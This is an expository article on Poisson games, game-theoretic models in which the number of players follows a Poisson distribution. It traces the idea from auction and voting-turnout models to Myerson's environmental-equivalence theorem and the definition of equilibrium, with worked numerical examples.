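# Poisson games: equilibrium when the number of players is random

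## Games with an unknown number of players before 1994

A Poisson game is a game-theoretic model in which the number of players is random and follows a Poisson distribution. Players know this distribution, and therefore the expected number of players, but not how many others are actually in the game. This lack of knowledge is called population uncertainty. The model goes back to *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1994), a working paper by the American economist Roger Myerson. Economists and political scientists have since used Poisson games mostly to study elections, but also competing firms, a lottery and coordination problems.

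### Players, actions and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to every player from each combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the result. A player may pick one action outright or use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action and leaves the choice to chance. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

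Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, give two examples small enough to solve by hand. Victory for a citizen's side is worth 1 and defeat 0, a coin toss settles a tie, and voting costs c, which is less than 1/2. Suppose that two citizens want the same side to win and that nobody opposes them. A single vote then secures victory, while no votes at all leave the result to the coin. Either citizen's payoffs are:

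| | The other votes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Abstain | 1 | 1/2 |

If one of the two citizens votes, the other should abstain, so there are two equilibria in which exactly one votes. In a third, mixed-strategy equilibrium, each citizen votes with probability q. If voting costs c, it yields 1 − c for certain, while abstaining yields q + (1 − q)/2 on average. These payoffs are equal when q = 1 − 2c. When c = 0.2, each citizen votes with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 0.8 from either action.

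If the two citizens are instead on opposite sides, voting raises each one's payoff by 1/2 − c whatever the other does, so both vote and the election ends in a tie. Each gets 1/2 − c, but would have got 1/2 if both had stayed at home.

In three papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi extended game theory to players who do not know everything about each other. In his Bayesian games, each player has a type, which covers everything about the player that affects what the player wants or knows. A voter's type, for example, might consist of a favoured candidate and a cost of voting. Players know their own types and assign probabilities to the types of the others. They derive these probabilities from a common prior, a probability distribution that all players accept as the starting point. A strategy prescribes an action for each type, and in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium every type does as well as it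 can given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. The usual version of the model still begins with a fixed list of players, so players may be uncertain about each other's types but know how many players there are.

### Between a list of players and a continuum

The players on such a list are atomic, meaning that there are finitely many of them and each can affect the outcome. For very large crowds, economists often use the opposite idealisation, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1973. His players form a continuum, like the points of a line segment, and each has zero weight. Payoffs depend on the fraction of the crowd that chooses each action, and no individual can change those fractions. This suits road traffic well, because drivers care how crowded each route is and a single car has a negligible effect on the crowding.

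Schmeidler also gave elections as an example, but a model with a continuum of voters cannot explain why anyone votes. People who care only about the result have a reason to vote only if the pivotal event, in which the other votes fall so that one more changes the result, has positive probability. In a continuum that probability is exactly zero, so these people would all stay home if voting were even slightly inconvenient.

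In a finite electorate, the probability of a tie is small and depends heavily on how evenly support is split. Suppose 10,000 other voters choose independently between two candidates. If each is equally likely to back either one, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 125. If each favours the first candidate with probability 0.51, the chance drops to roughly 1 in 900, and at 0.55 it is of the order of 1 in 10²⁴. A theory of voting has to account for these differences because the decision to vote depends on them, but in a model with a continuum of voters all these probabilities are zero.

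Models with a known list of players have the opposite problem, because they let voters' strategies depend on the exact size of the electorate. Real voters don't know whether it contains 10,000 people or 10,003. In *Random-Player Games*, Milchtaich compares these two kinds of model with a third, in which the number of players is finite but random. Each player then keeps some influence over the outcome, and nobody needs to know the exact number.

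### The Poisson distribution

The Poisson distribution is the standard description of how many events occur when a great many things could happen and each is individually unlikely, such as calls reaching a switchboard in an hour. If the expected number is n, the probability of exactly k is

Pr(k) = e⁻ⁿ nᵏ / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. It arises as a limit. If each of N people turns up independently with probability n/N, the number who come follows a binomial distribution, and as N grows with n held fixed that distribution approaches the Poisson.

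A single number, n, fixes the whole distribution. The mean is n, because multiplying each probability by k cancels one factor of k! and leaves n times a sum of Poisson probabilities, which add up to 1. The same cancellation, done twice, gives n² as the average of k(k − 1), so the variance is n² + n − n² = n and the standard deviation is the square root of n. With 10,000 expected players, the standard deviation is 100, and the actual number falls within 2 per cent of the mean about 95 times in 100. Someone who thinks turnout could easily be 20 per cent above or below expectation therefore cannot express that doubt with a Poisson distribution whose mean is known.

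Two further properties matter more for games. By the aggregation property, the sum of independent Poisson numbers is Poisson, and its mean is the sum of their means. Conversely, by the decomposition property, if each of a Poisson number of people is independently given a label with fixed probabilities, the number of people with each label is Poisson, and the numbers for different labels are independent of one another.

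Suppose that the expected number of players is 6 and that each player is of type A with probability 1/3 and of type B otherwise. The probability of finding a players of type A and b of type B is the probability that the total is a + b, multiplied by the binomial probability that exactly a of them are of type A:

[e⁻⁶ 6ᵃ⁺ᵇ / (a + b)!] × [(a + b)! / (a! b!)] × (1/3)ᵃ (2/3)ᵇ

The factor (a + b)! cancels, and what remains splits in two:

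[e⁻² 2ᵃ / a!] × [e⁻⁴ 4ᵇ / b!]

The numbers of type A and type B players follow Poisson distributions with means 2 and 4. The chance of exactly two players of type A is 0.271, the chance of exactly four of type B is 0.195, and the chance of both is their product, 0.053. Knowing that five players of type A have turned up doesn't help predict the number of type B. It would if the total were fixed at six, because only one player could then be of type B.

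Milchtaich notes that when a random number of players draw their types independently from one distribution, the numbers of players in separate groups are independent if the total is Poisson. This kind of independence is rare. It also holds when players are grouped by the actions they choose, so the numbers of votes for different options are independent too.

### Auctions with an unknown number of bidders

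Auction theorists began studying random numbers of participants in the 1980s because, in a sealed-bid first-price auction, how much bidders offer depends on how many rivals they expect. The highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the bid, so bidders offer less than the object is worth to them. A bidder who knew that nobody else had come would offer the lowest price the seller accepts.

McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders*, made the number of bidders a random variable, and Harstad, Kagel and Levin (1990), in *Equilibrium bid functions for auctions with an uncertain number of bidders*, studied the equilibrium bids. When bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, and their valuations are private and independent, the equilibrium bid is a weighted average of the best bids for each possible number of rivals. Each of these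 bids is weighted by the probability of facing that number of rivals times the chance of winning against them.

Suppose valuations in a first-price auction are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bidder who values the object at 0.5 thinks she is equally likely to face one rival or three. Her equilibrium bid would be 0.25 if she knew she faced one rival and 0.375 if she knew she faced three. When she doesn't know, she bids a weighted average of the two, with weights proportional to her chance of winning in each case. She wins half the time against one rival and one time in eight against three, so the lower bid gets four times the weight and she bids 0.275.

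The weighting keeps each bidder's expected payment the same as if the seller had announced the number of bidders. *Not Knowing the Competition*, a later empirical study, concludes from the auction theory of 1987 that uncertainty about the number of entrants is neutral for the seller's revenue when bidders are risk-neutral. Risk-averse bidders in a first-price auction bid relatively high to insure themselves against facing many rivals, so the seller gains when they don't know the number.

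*Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* (Matthews, 1987) examines whether bidders prefer to know how many others are bidding. It compares a first-price auction that conceals the number of bidders, a first-price auction that reveals it, and a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. When valuations are independent and buyers become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, they prefer the second-price auction most and the first-price auction with a concealed number least. If their aversion to a given risk does not change with wealth, they are indifferent among the three. Affiliation, a form of positive dependence in which one buyer's high valuation makes high valuations among the others more likely, strengthens the buyers' preference for disclosure and the seller's reason to conceal the number.

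These models take the random number of bidders as given and begin the analysis once the bidders have arrived. Levin and Smith (1994) objected to a related group of models, in which bidders choose whether to enter, because those models had exactly n of N potential bidders enter without explaining which ones. They instead let every potential bidder enter with the same probability, which makes the number of actual bidders random and sometimes zero. This approach still requires a known number N of potential bidders, and a list of potential players raises further problems when the number taking part has no upper limit. Another question was what a bidder should infer about the number of rivals from having been selected to bid, which need not match what the seller believes. The auction papers could deal with these points within one set of rules, where only the highest rival bid counts, but elections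 needed a more general approach because the whole tally matters.

### Voting when it costs something

Economists were meanwhile trying to explain why people vote. In the 1950s and 1960s, Anthony Downs, Gordon Tullock, and William Riker with Peter Ordeshook had argued that a rational citizen votes only if pB is at least c, where p is the probability of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit of the preferred result and c the cost of voting. In a large electorate, p seemed so small that nobody should vote. Some writers explained turnout by adding a sense of civic duty to the benefits of voting. Palfrey and Rosenthal found duty a poor explanation, because turnout responds to circumstances that affect p. Turnout in French legislative elections varied with the expected closeness of the race, and turnout in more than 2,000 school-district referenda in Oregon varied strongly with the size of the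 community.

They also saw a mistake in the puzzle. The calculation of p, the chance of being decisive, assumes that everyone else votes, but the conclusion is that nobody should vote. If nobody else votes, p is 1. Turnout and p depend on each other, so they must be found together in equilibrium.

Their model has two teams of citizens with opposite preferences, and every citizen knows the exact size of both. The model has many equilibria. With three citizens on each team and a voting cost of 20/81, for example, six equilibria follow a single pattern, in which two members of one team vote for certain and each member of the other votes with probability 0.29. In large electorates, the equilibria they found reduce to two kinds, one with almost no turnout and one in which turnout approaches twice the minority's share of the electorate. The second kind can exist even when the cost of voting is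 nearly 37 per cent of the benefit.

Suppose a team of 40 wants a change, a team of 60 does not, and the status quo wins ties. Palfrey and Rosenthal's conditions allow an equilibrium in which 39 specific members of the larger team vote, the other 21 stay at home, and each member of the smaller team votes with probability 39/40. A member of the smaller team can change the result only if all 39 teammates vote, which happens with probability (39/40)³⁹, or about 0.37. A voting cost of 0.37 therefore makes each of them indifferent between voting and staying at home. Average turnout is 78 per cent. If the cost falls to 0.1, the smaller team's voting probability must fall to 0.94 for the chance of being decisive to equal the new cost, so average turnout falls too.

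If the smaller team loses one member, each of the remaining 39 has 38 teammates, who can never match the 39 votes on the other side. No single vote can then alter the result, so all of them would do better to stay at home. The equilibrium therefore depends on everyone knowing the exact head count. It also requires 39 people in the larger team to know that they are the ones who must vote, but the model includes no way for them to know this.

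In the low-turnout kind of equilibrium, one defender of the status quo votes, and each member of a large opposing team votes with a probability that gives the team one vote on average. The number of opposing votes then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The lone defender wins if at most one opponent votes, which has probability 2/e, or about 0.74. The figure of 37 per cent is also a Poisson probability, 1/e, which is the chance of exactly one event when one is expected. In 1983, however, the Poisson distribution served only as an approximation for large teams of known size.

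Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, let citizens be unsure of one another's preferences and voting costs. They found that in a large electorate, only those whose net cost of voting is negligible or negative vote. The uncertainty removed much of the high turnout in the equilibria of 1983, which counts heavily against what had looked like a solution to the puzzle of why people vote.

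John Ledyard built uncertainty about preferences into a voting model in 1981, and returned to the subject in *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections* (1984). In the 1981 model, as Palfrey and Rosenthal describe it, each voter knows the size of the electorate, the positions of the two alternatives and his own preferences, but knows only the probability distribution of the other voters' preferences. Ledyard proved that a symmetric equilibrium exists, and that some people vote in it if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost for some citizens. He left open whether there could be more than one symmetric equilibrium.

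When a voting model fixes the number of citizens but makes each citizen's choice random, the vote totals for the two sides depend on each other. Suppose that each of 1,000 citizens votes left with probability 0.3, votes right with probability 0.3 and otherwise abstains. Each vote for the left comes from a citizen who might have voted right, so the two totals have a correlation of −0.43, and the correlation would be the same with a million citizens. To find the chance of a tie, a voter has to use the joint distribution of both totals among the other 999 citizens, and each extra candidate adds another total that depends on all the rest. Myerson reviewed voting games of this sort in 1994 and argued that assuming a known set of players can make their analysis "more complicated and unrealistic".

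## Why participants and outside observers hold the same beliefs (1994–1998)

When the number of players is random, each player must form a belief about how many others there are. Milchtaich gives an example in which this belief differs greatly from an outside observer's. A game has either one player or one million identical players, with equal probability, and players cannot see whether anyone else is there. An outside observer, who knows the rules and these probabilities but does not play, believes there is a 1/2 chance of a million players. For a player, the odds that there are other players are a million to one.

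If the game is run 2,000 times with new people each time, about 1,000 runs have one player and the other 1,000 have a million. About a billion people play in a crowd and 1,000 play alone. If every player guessed that nobody else was there, only about one in a million would be right.

### What a player learns from taking part

Milchtaich shows that in the standard model of a Bayesian game, each player in the example must assign probability 1/2 to having company. In that model, a state of the world settles everything that is uncertain, and every player has beliefs in every state. The players are identical and equally informed, so the probability that each assigns to having company is the same in all states. Beliefs that come from a common prior must also agree with the prior on average, so this constant probability must equal the prior probability of 1/2. The result matches the intuition that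 the players have received no news. They would know that they are in the game whether it had one player or a million, so they seem to have no reason to move away from 1/2.

The error is to give every player beliefs in every state. When the game has one player, 999,999 of the people who would have played in the larger game are not players. A player can therefore imagine a state in which he is not in the game, and he learns from taking part that this state has not occurred.

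Haviv and Ravner (2021), in *A survey of queueing systems with strategic timing of arrivals*, make this information explicit with an argument from earlier work by Haviv and Oz. Suppose the players come from a pool of potential players, all equally likely to be picked. If the pool contains one million people, each has one chance in a million of playing in the small game and is certain to play in the large one. The two games were equally likely beforehand, so for someone who has been picked, the large game is a million times as likely as the small one. If the pool contains a billion people, the chances of being picked are one in a billion and one in a thousand, and their ratio is still a million. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so players don't need to know it.

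The odds of a million to one depend on everyone in the pool having the same chance of playing. Suppose instead that Ann is always in the game and the other 999,999 people join her only in the large version. Ann learns nothing from taking part and is right to put the chance that others are playing at 1/2, while anyone else who plays can be certain of it. Models with population uncertainty also assume equal chances for players of the same type, because nothing distinguishes one from another.

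### The size-biased distribution

The same reasoning works for any prior distribution. Let Pr(k) be the prior probability that the game has exactly k players, let n be the expected number, and let N be the size of the pool. A member of the pool has a chance of k/N of being among k players. By Bayes' rule, a participant should therefore give a total of k a probability proportional to Pr(k) × k/N. These products add up to n/N, because the sum of k × Pr(k) over all k is the expected number of players. Dividing by n/N removes the pool from the formula and leaves

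Pr(k players in total, for a participant) = k Pr(k) / n

This is the size-biased distribution, which reweights the prior probability of each number k in proportion to k. Queueing theorists call it length-biased. A participant with k companions is in a game with k + 1 players, so the rule for the number of others is

Pr(k others, for a participant) = (k + 1) Pr(k + 1) / n

Suppose a game is equally likely to have one, two or three players. The expected number is 2, and a participant should assign probability 1/6 to being the only player, 1/3 to having one other player and 1/2 to having two others.

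The rule does more than exclude the possibility that nobody plays. If the number of players has a Poisson distribution with mean 1, an outside observer who hears that at least one person is playing puts the chance of exactly one player at 0.58, which is the prior probability of one player (0.37) divided by the probability of at least one (0.63). A participant puts the chance of being alone at only 0.37. The two differ because the observer would hear the same thing whether one person or five were playing, but any given person is five times as likely to be in a game with five players as in a game with one.

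Haviv and Ravner let the pool grow without limit, so that the rule also covers distributions with no upper bound, such as the Poisson. The expected number of players must be finite, because otherwise the weights k × Pr(k) sum to infinity and dividing them by their total does not give probabilities.

### How many others a participant expects

The expected total for a participant is the sum of k × k Pr(k)/n, which is the prior average of k² divided by n. Since the average of k² equals n² plus the variance, the expected total is n + variance/n. A participant who leaves herself out therefore expects

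n + variance/n − 1

other players. If the variance is greater than the mean, she expects more others than the observer expects players, and if it is smaller she expects fewer. In the example with one player or a million, the observer expects about 500,000 players and each participant expects about 999,998 others.

Four priors with the same mean of 2 give quite different results:

| Prior distribution of the number of players | Variance | Others a participant expects | Observer's probability of no players | Participant's probability of no others |
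|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Binomial: four people each join with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Poisson | 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Geometric: Pr(k) = (1/3)(2/3)ᵏ | 6 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

When the mean number of players is n, a participant expects n − 1 others if the number is fixed, n − n/N if it is binomial with a pool of N people, n if it is Poisson and 2n if it is geometric. Haviv and Milchtaich (2011), in *Auctions With a Random Number of Identical Bidders*, point out that size-biasing a binomial number of players leaves the number of others binomial, with a pool of N − 1 and the same probability of joining. The geometric distribution is a negative binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes before a given number of failures. Size-biasing raises that number of failures by one, so for a participant in the geometric game, the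 number of others is distributed like the number of successes before the second failure, which is on average twice the number before the first.

In the binomial game, people decide separately whether to join, so a participant learns nothing about anyone else from her own decision. The number of other participants she expects is lower than the observer's expected total only because the observer counts all four people and she leaves herself out. Her possible participation contributes 1/2 to the observer's expected total of 2. In a pool of N people with an expected total of n, each person contributes n/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows and n stays fixed. The binomial distribution then approaches the Poisson, and the difference between the two expectations disappears.

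If the number of players follows a geometric distribution, by contrast, a player learns something about the number of others from taking part. This distribution arises from drawing a mean from an exponential distribution and then drawing a Poisson number with that mean, and a participant has reason to believe that the mean was high.

Confusing the two points of view can lead to large errors. Haviv and Milchtaich analyse first-price auctions in which all bidders value the object at 1. If there is one object and bidders have enough money, each bidder's expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium is the probability that nobody else is bidding, because a bid of zero wins only in that case and all bids used in equilibrium must have the same expected payoff. With the geometric distribution in the table, the payoff is 0.111 and the highest bid is 0.889. An analyst who used the observer's probability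 of an empty auction instead would calculate a payoff three times too large and a highest bid of only 0.667.

### Why the Poisson distribution returns the prior

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, n, so variance/n is 1. A participant therefore expects n + 1 players in total, or n without counting themselves.

A participant can expect as many other players as an outside observer expects players in total, yet the two can hold different beliefs. Suppose that the number of players is zero or two, each with probability 1/2. Because the mean and variance are both 1, a participant expects one other player and the observer expects one player in total. But the participant is certain that there is exactly one other player, while the observer considers zero and two players equally likely.

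With a Poisson prior, the whole distribution agrees. Putting the Poisson formula into the rule for the number of others gives

(k + 1) × [e⁻ⁿ nᵏ⁺¹ / (k + 1)!] / n = e⁻ⁿ nᵏ / k!

because one factor of n cancels and (k + 1)! is k + 1 times k!. The right-hand side is the prior probability of k players.

No other distribution with a positive, finite mean has this property. If the probability of k others always equals the prior probability of k players, then (k + 1) Pr(k + 1)/n = Pr(k), which can be rearranged as

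Pr(k + 1) = n Pr(k) / (k + 1)

Each probability now determines the next, so Pr(1) = n Pr(0), Pr(2) = n² Pr(0)/2, Pr(3) = n³ Pr(0)/6, and in general Pr(k) = nᵏ Pr(0)/k!. These probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum of nᵏ/k! over all k is eⁿ, so Pr(0) must be e⁻ⁿ. This gives the Poisson formula, Pr(k) = e⁻ⁿ nᵏ/k!.

### Others and totals

A participant's belief about the number of other players is the same as an outside observer's belief about the number of all players. Their beliefs about the total therefore differ, though neither is mistaken. If the observer expects two players, the participant expects three, because she counts herself in addition to the two others she expects. The observer gives probability 0.271 to a total of exactly one player and 0.143 to a total of four or more, while the participant gives these totals probabilities of 0.135 and 0.323.

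*Poisson Price Dispersion* (Halevy and Milchtaich, 2005) describes a housing market in which every seller has to name a price in the weekend newspaper without knowing how many competing houses it will advertise. Halevy and Milchtaich write that a seller's presence in the market gives him no information about the number of other sellers. Suppose that the number of houses is Poisson with a mean of 2. Someone who has not seen the newspaper puts the chance that it advertises no houses at 0.135. A seller knows that it advertises at least one house, his own, but he also puts the chance of having no competitors at 0.135. His chance of finding a buyer depends on those other houses.

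Models of queues use the same property. In Glazer and Hassin's model, a Poisson number of customers choose when to arrive at a counter that serves them in order of arrival. Haviv and Ravner, who call this the pioneering model of their field, work through a later version in which customers also dislike being served late. With 20 customers expected and a particular set of costs, 59 per cent arrive before the counter opens. A customer who arrives just before opening expects to find 11.8 people ahead of her, the same number that an outside observer expects to see in the queue at that moment.

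If exactly 20 customers came and arrived in the same pattern, she would expect to find 11.2, because only 19 of them are other people. If the number of customers were geometric with a mean of 20, she would expect 23.6. Haviv and Ravner note that the analysis extends to distributions other than the Poisson, but customers' beliefs must then follow the size-biased rule.

### Environmental equivalence

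In most applications, players also differ in what they want or know, which is called their type, so a player needs a belief about the others' types as well as their number. The type profile lists how many players are of each type. A game has environmental equivalence if a player's belief about the type profile of the other players is the same as an outside observer's belief about the type profile of the whole game. A player's environment is everyone else in the game. Myerson used the term in his 1994 working paper.

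Players in a Poisson game draw their types independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' types from her own. Under the size-biased rule, the number of other players has the same distribution as the prior for the total number of players. In the earlier example with six expected players, two of type A and four of type B, a type A player expects two others of type A and four of type B. Counting herself, she expects three of type A and four of type B. A type B player expects the same numbers of others, so counting himself he expects two of type A and five of type B.

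Myerson published the theory in the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 1998, in an article also titled *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games*. Its main theorem characterises Poisson games by two properties, environmental equivalence and independent actions. The theorem applies to games with population uncertainty in general, where the numbers of players of each type can have any joint distribution.

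A short argument shows how strong environmental equivalence is. Take a game with two types whose expected numbers are a and b, and let Pr(i, j) be the prior probability of i players of type A and j of type B. A participant of type A is more likely to find herself in a game with many players of type A, so the size-biased rule now weights each profile by that number. Her probability of facing i others of type A and j of type B is (i + 1) Pr(i + 1, j)/a. Environmental equivalence requires this to equal Pr(i, j), so

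Pr(i + 1, j) = a Pr(i, j) / (i + 1)

For a participant of type B, the same reasoning gives

Pr(i, j + 1) = b Pr(i, j) / (j + 1)

Starting from the empty game and adding players one at a time, these two equations lead to

Pr(i, j) = Pr(0, 0) × (aⁱ / i!) × (bʲ / j!)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, Pr(0, 0) is e⁻ᵃ⁻ᵇ, and the formula becomes the product of two Poisson probabilities. The numbers of players of the two types are therefore Poisson and independent of each other. This independence follows from the requirement that players of both types hold the same beliefs as the observer, and did not have to be assumed. The same argument works for any finite number of types, and Milchtaich later extended the result to infinitely many.

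### Weaker forms of agreement

Milchtaich's paper distinguishes several weaker conditions that resemble environmental equivalence. All players hold the same belief about the number and types of the others exactly when players draw their types independently from one distribution. The number of players need not be Poisson. For example, if it is geometric with a mean of 2 and a coin toss decides each player's type, every participant expects two others of each type, but an outside observer expects only one player of each type.

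Types can also be independent in the sense that the number of players of one type is independent of the number of another. This independence does not even ensure that players agree among themselves. Suppose that the number of players of type A is zero or two with equal probability, and that the number of type B is an independent Poisson variable with a mean of 1. A player of type A is certain that there is exactly one other player of type A, while a player of type B thinks that there are none or two players of type A. A game with at least two types must be a Poisson game if players draw their types independently and the numbers of players of each type are also independent.

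Participants and an outside observer can also agree about the number of players but not about their types. If every participant's belief about the number of other players equals the observer's belief about the total, the total must be Poisson, but the players' types may still depend on one another. Suppose that a Poisson number of people play and a single fair coin toss makes them all type A or all type B. A type A player's belief about the number of others then matches the observer's belief about the total, as environmental equivalence requires. But she knows that the others are all type A, while the observer thinks it equally likely that all the players are type B.

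In an election where the coin toss decides which party everyone supports, a voter can infer from her own preference that nobody will vote for the other side, although she knows no more about turnout than the observer does. In a Poisson game with a known mean, she can infer nothing about the other votes from her own preference.

### Independent actions

The other property in Myerson's theorem is independent actions, which means that the numbers of players choosing different actions are independent random variables, whatever strategy the players use. In a Poisson game, this follows from the decomposition property, with each player's action as the label.

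The converse also holds. Take players of a single type, each of whom chooses left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of i players on the left and j on the right is

Pr(i + j) × [(i + j)! / (i! j!)] × pⁱ (1 − p)ʲ

Now add one player on the left and keep the number on the right at j. With k standing for i + j, the probability is multiplied by

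[p / (i + 1)] × [(k + 1) Pr(k + 1) / Pr(k)]

If the two numbers are independent, this factor cannot depend on j. When i is zero, k equals j, so (k + 1) Pr(k + 1)/Pr(k) must be the same for every k. If this constant is c, then Pr(k + 1) = c Pr(k)/(k + 1), which is the equation that led to the Poisson distribution earlier, with c in place of n.

The argument divides by Pr(k), so every number of players must be possible. Independence ensures this as long as the game is not always empty. If k people can play, they can all choose left or all choose right. By independence, it is then possible that nobody chooses either, so that nobody plays. It is also possible that k people choose left while another k choose right. Repeating this step shows that the number of players has no upper limit.

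When there are two types and at least three actions, the result for one type applies to each. Suppose type A players split between two actions while all type B players choose the third. Independent actions then requires the number of type A players to be Poisson, and swapping the types shows that the number of type B players is Poisson too. Now suppose all type A players choose one action and all type B players choose another. The number of players choosing each action then equals the number of players of that type, so the numbers of the two types must be independent. In such a game, either of Myerson's two properties therefore implies the other.

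The two properties are closely connected because both depend on how the ratio (k + 1) Pr(k + 1)/Pr(k) changes with k. Dividing this ratio by n gives a participant's probability of k others relative to the observer's probability of k players. With a geometric distribution the ratio rises with k, so participants expect more others than the observer expects players. Many players on the left are then a sign of a large population, and hence of many players on the right. With a binomial distribution the ratio falls, so participants expect fewer others than the observer expects players, and each player on the left leaves fewer people who could be on the right. The covariance between the two numbers is p(1 − p) × (variance − n). It is zero when the variance equals the mean, and in that case a participant also expects exactly n others.

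### What the two properties contribute

The probability of any outcome is easy to calculate because the numbers of players choosing different actions are independent, and environmental equivalence allows everyone to use the same calculation. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) sets out the formula. Average behaviour, τ(a), is the probability that a randomly drawn player takes action a, averaged over types. The number of players who choose a is Poisson with mean nτ(a), where n is the expected number of players. An action profile lists how many players choose each action, and its probability is the product of the separate Poisson probabilities. Each player, whatever her type, assigns this same probability to that profile among the others.

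In the game with six expected players, suppose that type A players vote left with probability 3/4 and type B players with probability 1/4, and that they otherwise vote right. The average probability of voting left is 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 5/12, so the expected number of votes is 2.5 for the left and 3.5 for the right. Multiplying the Poisson probabilities of k votes for each side and summing over all k gives a probability of 0.154 for a tie. An outside observer assigns this probability to a tie in the whole election, and each voter assigns the same probability to a tie among the other votes, in which case her own vote decides the result.

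By contrast, in an election with six known voters, two of type A and four of type B, who use the same strategies, the observer's probability of a tie is 0.319, but every voter knows that the other five votes cannot tie. Her vote can still create a tie if her side has two of those five votes. The chance that the left has two of them is 0.369 for a type A voter, who faces one A and four Bs, and 0.404 for a type B voter, who faces two As and three Bs. Each type therefore needs its own calculation, and neither matches the observer's.

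De Sinopoli and colleagues compare environmental equivalence with players' beliefs in a model with a continuum of players. Removing one person from a continuum changes nothing, so every player faces the same population that an observer sees. In a Poisson game, a player who leaves herself out lowers the count by one, but taking part also leads her to expect a larger total, and the two effects cancel exactly.

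## Equilibrium in a Poisson game (1994–1998)

Environmental equivalence and independent actions hold whatever the players want. To predict what they will do, the theory also needs payoffs and a definition of equilibrium. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta (2007), in *Undominated (and) Perfect Equilibria in Poisson Games*, closely follow Myerson's article of 1998 and define a Poisson game by five parts:

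- n, the expected number of players;
- T, a finite set of types;
- r, which gives the probability r(t) that a player is of type t;
- C, a finite set of at least two actions, the same for every type;
- u, the payoffs, where u_t(b, x) is what a player of type t receives from action b when the action profile of the other players is x.

The player's own action is not counted in x. Payoffs must be bounded, and they depend on how many other players choose each action but not on who those players are.

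In a small example election, three citizens are expected, and all of them want the same result, which is worth 1 to each. One vote secures it, and if nobody votes, a coin toss decides. Each citizen is type A with probability 1/3 and type B otherwise. Voting costs type A 0.1 and type B 0.3. A type A citizen who votes gets 0.9, while one who abstains gets 1 if anyone else votes and an expected 1/2 otherwise.

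A Poisson game can be a good approximation when there is a pool of potential players, although its definition doesn't include one. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) starts with a list of people, such as drivers, who each take part independently with their own probability. Poisson games arise as a limit of such games.

### Strategies belong to types

In a game with a list of players, each person on the list can have a different strategy. In the high-turnout equilibria of Palfrey and Rosenthal, for example, some members of a team vote for certain while others with the same preferences stay at home. In a Poisson game, a strategy σ assigns behaviour to types instead of to individuals, and σ_t(c) is the probability that a player of type t chooses action c.

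Myerson regarded this as a consequence of population uncertainty. In a passage that De Sinopoli and González Pimienta quote, he argues that players cannot think of each other's behaviour as a list of individual strategies, because no player knows exactly who the others are. The other players know of nothing that distinguishes two people of the same type, so they have no reason to expect different behaviour from them. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta stress that a model of population uncertainty would not be well constructed without this assumption, so it is not there just for convenience.

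Two type A citizens may still act differently. If half the people who could appear as type A always vote and the other half never do, everyone else expects a type A citizen to vote with probability 1/2. The strategy describes that expectation, and no citizen has to randomize.

Symmetry is much harder to defend when the game has a list of players. In the game with two citizens on the same side and a voting cost of 0.2, each gets 0.8 in the symmetric equilibrium. If one votes and the other abstains, the voter still gets 0.8 and the abstainer gets 1. Palfrey and Rosenthal therefore doubted that the symmetric equilibrium was the more reasonable one. But the better arrangement requires both citizens to know which of them is to vote, and people who don't know who else is in the game can't settle that.

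### From a strategy to an expected payoff

Suppose that everyone in the one-sided election expects type A citizens to vote and type B citizens to abstain. To find out what this means for a player, the first step is to work out average behaviour:

τ(c) = the sum over all types t of r(t) σ_t(c)

In the example, the average probability of voting is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3.

By the decomposition property, the number of type t players who choose c is Poisson with mean n r(t) σ_t(c). Adding up the types gives a Poisson number with mean nτ(c), and the numbers for different actions are independent. The probability of an action profile x is therefore a product with one factor for each action:

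P(x | σ) = the product over all actions c of e^(−nτ(c)) (nτ(c))^x(c) / x(c)!

The example has one expected vote and two expected abstentions. The probability that nobody votes is e⁻¹, or 0.368.

Up to this point, the calculation describes all the players as an outside observer sees them, whereas a player's payoff depends on what the others do. By environmental equivalence, P(x | σ) is also the probability that a player assigns to x among the others. The expected payoff from action b is then

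U_t(b, σ) = the sum over all action profiles x of P(x | σ) u_t(b, x)

For a mixture of actions, the expected payoff is the corresponding weighted average.

A type A citizen in the example expects one vote from the others, even though she intends to vote herself. She gets 0.9 from voting and would get 1 − 0.368/2 = 0.816 from abstaining, so she prefers to vote. A type B citizen also gets 0.816 from abstaining but would get only 0.7 from voting. Neither type wants to change, so the strategy is an equilibrium.

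The payoff formula uses the strategy only through the expected numbers nτ(c), so a player needs to know only one number for each action about the others' behaviour. This makes a Poisson game similar to a game with a continuum of players. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* applies this similarity to road traffic. The equilibria of a Poisson congestion game coincide with the Wardrop equilibria of a related game with a continuum of drivers, in which no driver could save time by taking another route. The Poisson game can therefore be solved with existing methods for continuum games, as long as the travel times in the related game account for random traffic.

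### Nash equilibrium and why one exists

A strategy σ is a Nash equilibrium of a Poisson game if players of each type use only actions that give them the highest expected payoff when everyone else follows σ. A player considering a different action takes the behaviour of all other players as given, including those of the same type, even though σ prescribes the same behaviour for everyone of that type.

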